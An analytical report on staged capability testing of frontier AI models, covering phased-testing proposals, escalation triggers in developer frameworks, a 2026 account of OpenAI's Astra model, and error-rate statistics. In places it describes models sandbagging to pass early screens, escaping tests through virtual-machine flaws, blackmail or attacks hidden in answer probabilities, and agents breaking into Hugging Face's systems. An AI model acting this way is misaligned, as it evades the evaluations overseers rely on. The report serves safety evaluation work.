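# Staged capability probing of AI models: what small early tests reveal and what they miss

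## What staged probing is and where the idea comes from

In staged probing, testers give an AI model a series of increasingly large tests, using each result to decide whether to continue, stop or change the next test. A developer might start with 100 hard multiple-choice questions, restricting the model's output to A, B, C or D. If the score looks ordinary, the testers let the model write short answers in free text. Next they give it tools, such as a command line, on a computer cut off from every other machine. The last stage is a full assessment, in which specialists try to bring out everything the model can do in one risk area, such as biological weapons or hacking, often with realistic simulations.

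Each step gives the model more room to act. One hundred multiple-choice answers with four options each carry at most 200 bits, about as much as 25 typed characters. Free text carries far more and might persuade the person who reads it. A model with a command line can run programs. Testers also learn more from the later steps. A multiple-choice score gives some evidence about knowledge and reasoning, but very little about whether a model can carry out a plan from start to finish.

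### Terms

Most of the models discussed here are large language models, which produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Their behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training first adjusts these weights until the model predicts text well, then adjusts them further so that it follows instructions and completes tasks. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at one point during training. Testers can examine a checkpoint long before the finished model exists, though an early one may not yet be able to answer questions in the expected form.

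A benchmark suite is a fixed set of test tasks that testers run in full and score the same way for every model. In AXRP's episode *34* (2024), a podcast interview, the evaluator Beth Barnes contrasts a benchmark, which is usually just a data set, with a capability evaluation, which is closer to a protocol. In an evaluation, testers first run the model on practice tasks and fix failures unrelated to ability, then run the real test and watch for signs that the measurement has gone wrong.

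Much of that work is elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, extra training and computing time that testers use to bring out what a model can do. METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sorts a model's failures into three groups. Some are spurious and easy to fix, and METR says testers should fix all of them. Others are real limits with no obvious remedy, and testers should make an honest effort to overcome these on the practice tasks, then let the remaining failures stand. The third group has easy fixes that might cause trouble on other tasks. The people who tested GPT-4 for OpenAI in 2023 encountered a fixable failure. They had no good way to connect the model to the internet, so a person browsed for it, following commands such as "click on this". One of the testers explains in Asterisk's *Crash Testing GPT-4* that they expected browsing tools to arrive soon and did not want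 their conclusions to depend on the lack of one.

A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer or a rule requires stronger safeguards. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a Frontier Model Forum report on practice among the large developers that belong to it, gives the example of a model able to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

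"Staged probing" is a descriptive name for a practice that goes by several others. The Frontier Model Forum writes of "leading indicators" and lightweight assessments. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) has a "leading indicators assessment", which rules out some scenarios early, and a "deeper capability assessment" for the scenarios that matter most. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI relies on what CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calls "light-touch evaluations" throughout a model's life. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin summarises the same code as lighter-touch evaluations at trigger points, followed by a full risk assessment before the model goes on the market. These schemes all combine a light early assessment with a more demanding later one, but they differ considerably in how strictly the first determines the second. The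 Frontier Model Forum cautions that developers often run the different kinds of assessment in parallel or alternate between them.

### From early warning to phased testing

Testing before the end of training was already a standard recommendation in 2023. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed a schedule that begins before the training run. Developers would first study weaker models, from earlier runs and small experiments, to try to forecast what the planned model will be able to do. During the run they would test for dangerous capabilities at regular intervals, and a sufficiently worrying result would be grounds to delay or pause. They would also release the model gradually, increasing its exposure to the outside world as evidence of its safety accumulates. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) likewise recommended testing for dangerous capabilities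 during training and immediately after it, using tests that are cheap and can be applied in the same way to every model.

Hillebrandt (2023), in *When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests*, proposed replacing the regular intervals with shrinking ones. The concern was models with better data or algorithms, because a developer can measure computing power exactly but can only guess how much a new algorithm will help. The developer should therefore train the new model with a small amount of computation first, say 10^19 arithmetic operations, then stop to test it. If it already beats the previous best model trained with the same amount of computation, a large jump lies ahead. The check that takes the least effort is the model's error at predicting text, which developers track anyway. Benchmarks of real abilities come next, along with tests for dangerous ones such as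 deception or hacking. Past 10^22 operations, the gaps between tests would shorten exponentially, and a sudden break in the trend would stop the run automatically.

Hillebrandt also noted that these breaks, which look like sudden jumps in ability, can come partly from coarse scoring. If a test gives credit only for an exactly correct final answer, the score stays flat while a model gets more of the intermediate steps right, and then leaps. This matters for any scheme that treats a jump as a warning.

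All of these proposals concern when and how often to test. An informal proposal called phased testing concerns what the model can do during a test. It starts from one particular failure. Suppose that a model in training suddenly becomes far better than any human at hacking and manipulation, and that it has aims its developers did not intend. Unaware of this, the developer runs its usual broad suite of thousands of queries on the latest checkpoint. Some queries execute the model's code on virtual machines, and others produce text for employees to read. The model finds a flaw in a virtual machine, or blackmails one of the readers, and escapes before anyone has looked at the scores that should have revealed the jump.

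The remedy is to put the most constrained tests first:

1. Run a set of tests that minimises both the number of tokens the model may output and the choice of tokens open to it. The 100 multiple-choice questions at the head of this section are an example, with the probability of every token except the four letters set to zero.
2. If the score is high enough to frighten the developer, pause development at that point, before the model has had an opening.
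3. If it is not, repeat with a slightly less constrained set, and so on upwards.

This need not involve much new work, because developers already have most of the tests and could probably get most of the benefit by reordering them and adding an alert for high scores. The alert is essential because the order makes no difference if the suite runs from start to finish overnight and people read the results in the morning.

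Phased testing has two limits, both acknowledged in the proposal. First, a model that deliberately underperforms, which is called sandbagging, will pass through the early phases unnoticed. The hope is that developers can train this behavior away on tasks whose answers they can check. Second, a vastly superhuman model might escape during even the narrowest test, or before it. For instance, it might hide an attack in the digits of the probabilities it assigns to answers A, B, C and D, which other software then processes. That seems far-fetched, but nobody can rule out tricks that only a much more capable system would think of. Phased testing is therefore meant for models that are capable enough to exploit a broad test suite but are neither deceptive nor capable enough to beat a narrow one.

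How much the order matters also depends on how suddenly abilities appear. If they grow smoothly from one checkpoint to the next, the previous round of tests will show the model approaching the dangerous range, and the developer can tighten the next round. The scenario above requires a sudden jump between two rounds. That possibility is hard to dismiss, because Shevlane and colleagues note that some capabilities emerge only at greater scale, and they list this among the main limits on forecasting from smaller models. More frequent testing shortens the interval in which a jump could go undetected, so the schemes for frequent testing and for narrow testing can partly substitute for each other.

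One commenter on the proposal thought the idea applied to more than preventing escapes, and divided the tests into three kinds by purpose. Qualification tests come first and take very few resources. A model that fails them has almost certainly not made a jump in capability, unless it is sandbagging. Safety tests give the model very little access and check whether thorough testing would itself be dangerous. The third kind measures the model thoroughly. The developer runs the first two kinds all the time, starts thorough measurement once a model passes the qualification tests, and stops it if the safety tests show that the model is too capable.

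This scheme reserves thorough testing for models in a middle range of capability. Thorough testing of weaker models wastes money because they have nothing worth measuring, and thorough testing of stronger ones is dangerous. The scheme therefore rules out detailed measurement of the most capable models, which people would most want to measure, until someone builds a safer place to test them.

### Saving money, getting warning, limiting harm

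Behind these proposals lie three different reasons for testing in stages, and people often run them together.

The most obvious reason to test in stages is that thorough tests take more time and resources. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers can compare a new model with older ones on automated benchmarks within days. Closer tests of specific dangerous skills take from a few days to a couple of weeks, and longer if something unexpected turns up. Trials in which novices attempt laboratory work with and without the model's help take so many resources that developers may not be able to run them on every model. Hard tests may also reveal little about a weak model. If it scores close to zero on every task, testers can't tell whether it is slightly weak or very weak, and they would have learned more from an easier test that took fewer resources. A screening test is an early test that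 takes few resources and is used only to decide whether a model needs closer testing. Developers with many training runs can hardly do without one.

Early warning is a separate reason for staging, and it would hold even if full assessments cost nothing. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that an AI model can do harm before it has any customers, unlike a car, which is crash-tested before sale because the danger lies mostly in customers' use. Thieves can steal the model's weights, employees can misuse it in secret, and a model with unintended aims can sabotage research or try to copy itself out while the company uses it internally. Theft is the hardest of these to undo. A company can end misuse through public access by withdrawing the model, but thieves can take the weights as soon as they exist, whether or not training continues. METR asks developers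 to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, and still regards testing before release as probably necessary.

Some risks need attention earlier than others. Misuse by people with few resources becomes serious mainly once a model is widely available, so the Frontier Model Forum treats it as a risk developers can address closer to release. Autonomous action, deception, and skills that would make the model worth stealing to a well-equipped thief can matter during training.

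A test can also cause harm. Shevlane and colleagues warned in 2023 that, in the extreme case, a badly managed test of whether a model can copy itself across computers could end with the model doing so. They also gave a milder example that had already happened. While testing GPT-4 before its release, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) used the model to write deceptive messages sent to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* calls the evaluation preliminary and reports ARC's conclusion that the model was probably not yet able to replicate autonomously and gather resources.

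The test started an argument that continues today. Critics said that nobody would study a new pathogen by exposing unsuspecting people to it, and that a model of unknown ability should not have had any way to reach outsiders or cloud servers. Defenders answered that a researcher stood between the model and the worker and could withhold any message, and that OpenAI's staff and some customers had been using the same model for some time under much looser supervision. The defenders seem to have the stronger argument for GPT-4, since the test added little to the risk of a release that was coming anyway. But because their argument depends on that release, it doesn't justify testing a half-trained checkpoint that nobody outside the testing team has used. That concern is no longer purely hypothetical, since models under test reached systems outside the test in several incidents in 2026.

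One sequence usually serves all three purposes, because small tests tend to be cheap, quick and harmless. But the purposes can sometimes require different sequences. Suppose a developer has two tests to run on a new checkpoint. One is SWE-bench, an automated benchmark of real software problems, which is cheap to run but requires testers to execute code the model has written. The other is a new set of virology questions, which is expensive because specialists still have to write the questions and doctors have to answer them for comparison, but the model only picks options from a list. To save money, the developer would run SWE-bench first, but to limit the risk from the testing itself, they would start with the virology questions.

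A tester who wants the earliest possible warning might begin by tracking how well the model predicts scientific or technical text, as the Frontier Model Forum suggests. This can be measured from the start of training, while benchmarks can be uninformative until the model has had its later training. Later in training, the same tester would want to use tasks with tools as early as possible, and to give credit for partial success, because the first signs of autonomous ability will show up there. A tester worried about escape leaves those same tasks until last.

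The cheapest tests may also become less likely to be the safest. Restricting a model to four letters costs nothing, but keeping a very capable model under close watch, on shielded machines and away from direct human contact, could cost more than the test itself. Running the cheapest tests first would then be a different policy from running the safest tests first, and a developer would have to say which one it follows. Many developers have now written down escalation triggers, which are the results, dates or amounts of training at which the next stage must begin. It is worth asking which of the three purposes each trigger serves.

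The alternative to staged probing is to wait for the finished model and evaluate it once, thoroughly. This lets testers examine the model that people will actually use, after all its training and with the best elicitation they can manage. It also avoids the risk that a screening test wrongly clears a model, which then never reaches the stronger test that would have caught the error. The rest of this report therefore examines what a sequence of tests can reveal that one full evaluation of the finished model cannot, and what capabilities the sequence may miss.

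## From a cheap first test to a full assessment: what triggers the next stage

In an April 2025 report, the Frontier Model Forum arranges its members' assessments into three steps. A developer first compares the new model with older ones, then tests for specific skills an attacker would need, and finally simulates a large part of an attack. The developer can stop at any step that gives good enough reason to think the model is safe, and continues only if the evidence so far is inconclusive.

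Many models never reach the first step. A company with several research groups may exempt any model trained with less than a set amount of computation, unless the model has a worrying speciality, such as training mainly on biological sequences. Models that the company expects to stay well behind the frontier on general benchmarks are usually exempt too. METR has proposed thresholds for such models that take little effort to apply.

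### Three steps, and what ends each one

The comparison with older models uses automated benchmarks, so it takes only days. For biological risks, a developer might use LAB-Bench, a set of practical research tasks, and WMDP, a set of questions about knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system. SWE-bench gives some indication of a model's autonomy, and GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, gives some indication of its general ability. The developer may run only part of a benchmark at first, then run the rest if the score is near the worrying range.

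The process ends here if the new model does worse than one the developer has already judged safe without safeguards, or if it does about as well as one that particular safeguards have made safe and the developer will use the same safeguards on the new model. Both conditions depend on the earlier judgement. If the testers cleared the older model by mistake, every later model that scores slightly lower will also pass because of that mistake.

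If the new model outscores all the older ones, the developer has to consider how far the model is from the capability threshold and how well benchmark scores predict real ability. A modest gain could be serious near the threshold but is tolerable far from it, where even a large measurement error would not bring the model close. Many developers therefore decide in advance to run fuller tests after a certain amount of improvement or a certain length of time, however distant the threshold seems.

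The Frontier Model Forum suggests that low scores may also call for a closer look in two cases. In the first, the model has gained a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer, that the old benchmarks don't measure. In the second, it scores so far below expectations that a broken test or deliberate underperformance is a more likely explanation than a lack of ability.

The second step starts by identifying what currently stops people from doing the harm. Specialists might decide, for example, that novices fail to make biological weapons because they lack laboratory skills. Testers would then check whether the model can make up for that lack, perhaps by asking it to troubleshoot virology experiments and comparing its answers with those of medical professionals. For cyberattacks, they may give it hacking challenges of known difficulty. Testers also put much more work into elicitation,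 often using a version of the model that rarely refuses requests and has had extra training in the dangerous skill. The assessment may include automated tests, manual tests, technical analysis, expert review and sometimes another attempt at elicitation, so it can take a couple of weeks.

The process ends here if the model lacks at least one skill that the attacker can't do without. This saves a lot of work, because one missing skill blocks the whole attack and nobody needs to measure the rest. But the specialists must be right about which skills are indispensable. If they regard thinking up new biological threats as a bottleneck, for instance, a model that is bad at this could still help an attacker in ways that nobody tested. An attacker could also combine two models that each have a skill the other lacks, or wait for better tools.

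If the model gets past every bottleneck the specialists can identify, the developer can either add safeguards as a precaution or go on to the third and final step. In this step, novices might simulate the main stages of making a weapon, some with the model and some with only ordinary online resources. In a hacking test, the model might try to find and exploit new flaws in test software without human guidance. The Frontier Model Forum gives no typical duration for these simulations. The process ends if the model helps little in realistic conditions or if the added risk is small. Otherwise, the developer uses the results to estimate the risk and judge whether the proposed safeguards are enough.

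Even a simulation may overstate the danger, because the organisers give participants a laboratory, materials and a clear goal, all of which real attackers would have to find for themselves. A small trial may also understate the danger, because statistical noise can hide a real effect.

Developers sometimes have a good reason to take these steps out of order. To set a pass mark for the second step, a developer needs to know which scores correspond to real help for an attacker, and the best evidence on that comes from the third step. It might therefore run a trial with novices early, to check that the skills it has been treating as bottlenecks really are bottlenecks. The Frontier Model Forum suggests running such trials periodically and applying the results to comparable models.

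A high score on an early test doesn't show that a model is dangerous. In its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which explains how the company complies with new AI laws, OpenAI notes that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but passing them does not establish that it has. This is to be expected when a test measures a skill that is necessary but not sufficient. A model that knows no virology can't give expert help with a virus, but one that knows a lot of virology may not be able to either. A high score is therefore only a reason to test further, though a low score, if genuine, can be enough to rule the capability out.

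### What the written rules require

A developer needs one kind of trigger to start the first test and another to decide whether a model goes on to the next. For the first, Microsoft's February 2026 rules require its leading indicators assessment for any model that falls under the frontier requirements of the EU AI Act or of similar laws in California and New York. The company runs the assessment during and after pre-training (the text-prediction stage), after the later stages of training, and before deployment. It then repeats the assessment at least every six months, because further training and better tools can make an existing model more capable.

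Microsoft also runs the assessment when it fine-tunes a model using more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If another company built the original and Microsoft doesn't know how much computation that took, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

The benchmarks cover six general abilities, including scientific reasoning, planning and tool use, and software engineering. Microsoft treats these as precursors of dangerous abilities and intends to move to more direct tests as they improve. For now, a model with a narrow and dangerous speciality could get unremarkable scores. Microsoft uses only benchmarks where the best models typically score below 70%, which leaves room for a better model to stand out.

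Any model "demonstrating frontier capabilities" then moves to the deeper assessment, which involves adversarial testing, stronger elicitation and, where appropriate, outside experts. The assessment ends with a rating from low to critical for each risk. Microsoft doesn't specify a score at which a model counts as frontier. Any such score would soon be outdated, because the 70% rule requires Microsoft to replace benchmarks as models improve. But without a published score, outsiders can't check whether a particular model should have moved to the next stage.

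OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) divides testing in a similar way. The first stage consists of "scalable evaluations", automated tests with pass marks that OpenAI fixes in advance. OpenAI runs them with the best available tools, the highest settings and a version of the model that almost never refuses, so the tests save resources through automation rather than weaker elicitation.

The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal OpenAI committee. It can conclude that the model has crossed a capability threshold or that it hasn't, or it can ask for a "deep dive", such as red-teaming by experts, laboratory studies or tests by an outside organisation. A high score therefore doesn't oblige OpenAI to run a deep dive. The committee decides case by case, even for models that may be near the highest threshold, and the company's leadership can reject its recommendations. This discretion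 helps when a test is flawed, but it also gives a company in a hurry some room to find reasons to skip further testing.

OpenAI's scalable evaluations may also come too late, because they are compulsory only before deployment. Its framework sets two thresholds in each risk area, High and Critical. A High model needs safeguards against misuse before release, but a Critical model needs safeguards during development. OpenAI applies the framework to an earlier checkpoint if it forecasts that the model could pose a severe risk while still in development, so early warning of the most dangerous models depends on that forecast.

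Growth in computation can trigger the next stage without such a forecast. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic committed to testing its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective computation (training computation adjusted for better algorithms). In October 2024 it changed the trigger to a fourfold increase or six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. A preliminary assessment would establish whether a model had reached either threshold, and if it had, a comprehensive assessment would follow. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, so these figures are mainly of historical interest. In the 2024 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

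The time limits are meant to catch improvements that don't show up in a count of computation. Such improvements have become more important. OpenAI pointed out in 2025 that advances in reasoning can produce new capabilities with less training than before. A developer who waits for computation to quadruple could miss a large improvement of this kind.

A company that signs the EU's Code of Practice has to run lighter-touch evaluations at trigger points it defines itself, for instance by time, training computation, stage of development or user access. Two companies could therefore both follow the code and test at very different times.

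Most of these triggers are meant to save effort or give early warning. Microsoft mentions both purposes, and Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's intervals are mainly for warning. None of the rules orders the tests by how much they allow the model to do, as phased testing would require.

### Why the trigger lies below the threshold

Google DeepMind calls its first-stage tests early-warning evaluations. In the 2025 version of its framework, it sets the alert at a score suggesting that the model could reach a dangerous level of capability before the next round of tests. An alert set at the dangerous level itself might come only after the model had reached it.

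An invented example shows how a developer might set such an alert. Suppose a capability threshold corresponds to a score of 60% on some test. Models have gained up to 15 points between one round of testing and the next. Better prompting and tools might add another 10 points to the score the testers obtained. Because the test has a limited number of questions, the score could also be 5 points too low by chance. The developer should then set the alert at 60 − 15 − 10 − 5 = 30%.

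A model that scores 29% avoids further testing. In the worst case, it would score 34% without measurement error, and 44% with good elicitation as well. By the next round, its score could rise to 59%, still just below the threshold. If the developer had set the trigger at 60%, a model that scored 59% could reach 89% before anyone tested it again.

The developer adds up the three worst cases because only the measurement error is random in this example. Independent random errors tend to cancel out in part, but growth and weak elicitation both leave the model more capable than its score indicates, so the developer can't count on one to offset the other.

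The price of the margin is that a developer with a trigger at 30% will run full assessments on many models that are nowhere near 60%. The Frontier Model Forum says that developers may prefer to err on this side, since missing a dangerous capability has worse consequences than an unnecessary test. A developer who finds this too expensive can try to shrink the margin:

- Testing twice as often would halve the allowance for growth, if the model improves steadily, and raise the trigger to 37.5%.
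- Stronger elicitation in the first stage would remove part of the 10 points. It probably wouldn't remove all of them, and OpenAI regards any single attempt at elicitation as a lower bound on what people will eventually get out of a model.
- More questions would reduce the measurement error.

These all make the first test more expensive, so the developer has to choose between paying for a better first test and paying for more full assessments.

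The subtraction also leaves out the time a full assessment takes, during which training may continue. Anthropic allowed for this in 2023 by combining a test after every fourfold increase in effective computation with a sixfold safety margin. A model that just missed the trigger at one test would still have a factor of 1.5 of that margin left at the next, so the company could evaluate it without having to stop training.

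Percentage points are a rather poor unit for such a margin. Scores on many tests rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the top, so growth measured on weak models may poorly predict growth after 30%. A margin based on past growth also doesn't protect against a sudden jump between checkpoints.

### GPT-6 Astra

In August 2026 an early result changed how OpenAI developed Astra, a model it had not yet released. After a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments, the company announced on August 7 that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. A model is at this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High.

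The result was preliminary, but OpenAI acted on it immediately. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation, so that staff could interrupt risky activity.

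*Path to Astra* (2026) describes a separate two-week pause in the same period, which affected some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning, including some of Astra's. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI paused it because, during a test in July, its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved in the break-in.

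By August 18, some of Astra's training and evaluations met the new requirements, though a significant number of jobs were still waiting. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Meanwhile, it carried out smaller training runs and evaluations to see how the models behaved, check the safeguards and gather more evidence that the models would act as intended, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It restarted the large run on August 28, once new safety and security requirements were in place.

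The smaller runs were also a kind of staging. The first tests on Astra had measured what the model could do, while these runs were meant to establish whether OpenAI could safely train similar models at a larger scale. OpenAI did not announce what result would have kept the large run on hold, so it is hard to tell how much lifting the hold depended on the smaller runs and how much on finishing the security work.

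On September 1 OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark on turning known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score doesn't show how much further the ability extends, and OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the material in training. So it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, with far less output, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

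In expert-led assessments, Astra also attacked a well-protected browser and operating system. It broke out of the browser and ran commands on the host computer, and it found a way to go from an ordinary user account to full control of the operating system.

This evidence resembles the three steps described above: a comparison with an older model, a test of a critical skill, and then something close to a whole attack. But OpenAI gives no dates for the individual tests, and experts had already contributed to the August 7 announcement, so the company may well have run several kinds of test at once.

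The Hugging Face incident had already led OpenAI to tighten its controls, and OpenAI would probably have taken some of the precautions without any result from Astra. But two changes seem to come directly from the early result. OpenAI extended its monitoring, which it had previously required only for reinforcement learning and evaluations, to all use of Astra with tools. It also applied its strictest security requirements to all work involving the model.

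OpenAI began to introduce these measures 25 days before it reached its final conclusion. If it had waited, it would have spent those weeks working under weaker controls with a model it now considers Critical. The precautions caused delays, and OpenAI estimates that its monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computation as the activity being monitored. If Astra had turned out to be below the threshold, OpenAI could have lifted the extra restrictions and would have lost only the time and computation.

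It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its own rule. The *Preparedness Framework* requires it to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In August it paused only the work that fell short of its new controls. However, it had not yet determined that Astra was Critical, and it specified stricter controls for the work that continued. But OpenAI mentions in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out. If it had done the same here, the rule would have applied from August 7. The *Preparedness Framework* left the Critical standard for OpenAI to specify later, so outsiders had no prior standard to check the August controls against.

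Outsiders also don't know how Astra scored in the first tests, how close earlier checkpoints had come, or how much work OpenAI paused. One alarm that OpenAI later judged correct is no evidence of how often the first tests miss a capability, because a model they wrongly cleared would not have led to an announcement.

### Moving the triggers into training

In 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework before any of its models reached Critical, but Astra apparently reached that level before the update. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company was still rewriting the document on August 18. Two weeks later, OpenAI used the 2025 definition to classify Astra. No new version appears among the posts from October 7 to November 9, 2026, on OpenAI's *Safety* news page.

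The new rules may well apply earlier in a model's development. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said it was working on a framework for this. Each large run would then need its own justification, whereas the 2025 rules mostly require tests before deployment.

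On November 30 OpenAI proposed limits for the whole industry. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. The first threshold would depend on whether they could still reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggested measuring progress towards the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of a model's error at predicting text, along with other evaluations.

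Perplexity has some appeal as a trigger because it is available early. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. The second weakness is serious because OpenAI itself singled out reasoning in 2025 as a way for models to gain new capabilities with less training. OpenAI has published perplexity figures for its own models, but it calculated them with internal code, and nobody outside the company can verify them.

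## How much a small test can show: error rates and stopping rules

A screening test's miss rate is the share of capable models it fails to flag, and its false alarm rate is the share of incapable models it flags. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary full assessment, while a miss means a capable model never gets one.

### What staging saves and what it misses

Suppose a developer has 20 models, counting checkpoints and fine-tuned versions, and 2 of them have some dangerous capability. Screening a model costs 1 unit and a full assessment costs 50. The screening test has a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 20%. On average, it flags 1.8 of the 2 capable models and 3.6 of the other 18, so the developer runs 5.4 full assessments. Screening and full assessments together cost 20 + 270 = 290 units, compared with 1,000 for fully assessing all 20 models. But the developer misses 0.2 capable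 models on average, and misses at least one in about a fifth of such batches.

Whether screening is worthwhile depends on the developer's budget. A developer with 1,000 units could fully assess all 20 models. Screening them first would save 710 units but miss 0.2 capable models on average, which makes sense only if the harm from a miss is equivalent to less than 3,550 units, or 71 full assessments. That limit seems far too low for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. But a developer with only 300 units and no screening test could assess just 6 of the 20 models and, if it picked them at random, would miss 1.4 of the 2 capable ones on average.

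The calculation also assumes that full assessments never miss a capable model. If they miss 5% of the capable models they examine, the whole sequence misses 14.5% (1 − 0.9 × 0.95), because both the small test and the full assessment have to detect each capable model.

A pass is also less reassuring when capable models are common. In the example, a model that passes the screening test has a 1.4% chance of being capable, down from 10% before the test. If 10 of the 20 models were capable, the same test would miss one of them on average, and a model that passed would have an 11% chance of being capable. So a test that worked well on last year's models could give a developer much less reassurance this year, even if its error rates haven't changed.

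To reduce misses, the developer might add a second screening test with the same error rates and fully assess any model that either test flags. If the two tests make their errors independently, both will miss a capable model only 1% of the time. If they miss for the same reason, the second test will miss every capable model that the first one missed, and the rate stays at 10%. Here are the average results, assuming that false alarms are independent, that full assessments are perfect, and that the developer runs the second test only when it could change the decision:

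| Design | Cost in units | Capable models missed |
|---|---|---|
| Full assessment of every model | 1,000 | 0 |
| One screening test | 290 | 0.2 |
| Two tests, either can flag, independent misses | 458 | 0.02 |
| Two tests, either can flag, shared misses | 449 | 0.2 |
| Two tests, both must flag, independent misses | 142 | 0.38 |

If the tests share the same misses, the developer uses 159 more units than a single test would need and catches nothing extra. Reality probably lies in between. If half of the first test's misses have a cause that would make any test of that type miss, a second test lowers the miss rate to about 5%, and further tests of the same type can't push it below that.

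Kaur makes a more general version of this argument in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026). If a model recognises that it is being tested and follows a single strategy, all the test results depend on that strategy. Testers who combine the results can't learn more about the model's safety than they would from knowing the strategy itself. A second test is therefore more useful if its format, prompting and tools differ from the first than if only the questions change.

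The 10% miss rate is invented, and developers rarely know the real figure. To measure it, testers need positive controls, which are models they already know have the capability. Kaur says AI companies routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect them.

Even a perfect record on positive controls may not establish much. Testers would need 29 of them without a miss to be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 10%. The controls would also have to be reasonably independent. If a developer fine-tunes one model 29 times on similar data, the copies may share the same weaknesses, in which case testers will learn little more than they would from one.

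A single miss rate is also a simplification, since a test is more likely to catch a model far above a capability threshold than one just above it. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, place all dangers on one scale and take the highest level that any test detects as the estimate of how dangerous the model is. If the tests are equally sensitive at all levels, the chance of missing that a model at level y has crossed a threshold y* is

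exp(−k(y − y*)),

where k is the sensitivity. With k = 1, the chance is 100% exactly at the threshold, 37% one unit above it and 5% three units above it. This is another reason to set the escalation trigger well below the threshold. The model is crude, and it allows no false alarms, because it assumes that a test for a danger beyond the model's ability always comes out negative. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the effort between tests near the current frontier, which track progress, and tests for more severe dangers, which limit how late a developer can notice that a model has crossed a threshold.

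### What a run of failures rules out

Early tests of dangerous capabilities often end with the model failing every task. If the model's true success rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The largest success rate that still has a 5% chance of producing such a run is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), an exact formula that appears in *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026). This is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n failures and no successes, statisticians can therefore be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 3/n, a result they call the rule of three.

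A model that fails all 100 attempts could therefore still have a success rate of 3%. How much that matters depends on how much time and effort each attempt takes. A hacker who can check automatically whether an attack worked could run the model 100 times and, at 3%, would have a 95% chance of at least one success. Someone who needs a month in a laboratory to test each answer gets much less from the same model.

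Medical researchers have used the rule for decades to interpret drug trials in which nobody had a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who review such trials, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for the effect, how many patients they studied and for how long. For an AI model, the first of these questions becomes how well the testers elicited its abilities. One hundred failures with poor prompting put an upper limit on the model's success rate with that prompting, but testers learn little from them about what the model could do with better tools.

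The bound is also easy to mistake for an estimate. As *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes, the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. A model that fails all ten tasks might have a success rate of 25% (the exact bound for ten trials is 26%), but it might also have no ability at all.

The number of prompts a test needs grows quickly as the behaviour gets rarer. Kaur calculates the chance that a model will produce no harmful output in a test of a given size. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, a model has a 59% chance of a clean result on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used safety benchmark. With 2,100 prompts the chance is still 12%, and getting it below 5% takes 2,995. If the true rate is 1 in 100, 299 prompts are enough to get it below 5%. So a test of a few hundred tasks can be nearly useless for rare behaviour even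 when it is quite informative about common behaviour.

These figures all depend on the trials being independent, but benchmark questions often come in families built from the same template. If each family has 25 questions and the results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, Kaur finds that the questions carry only about 29% as much information as the same number of independent questions. One hundred questions would count as roughly 29 independent ones, so the bound after 100 failures would rise from 3% to about 10%.

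It can even be unclear what counts as a trial. In a safety test of Claude 2, Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that 4 prompts led to a harmful response. Kaur points out that this gives a rate per prompt, but users receive individual responses, and nobody can work out the rate per response because Anthropic didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. The problem is worse when a human expert attacks the model. Someone who sends 100 messages, adapting each one to the last reply, has carried out only one trial and has to start over to get a second.

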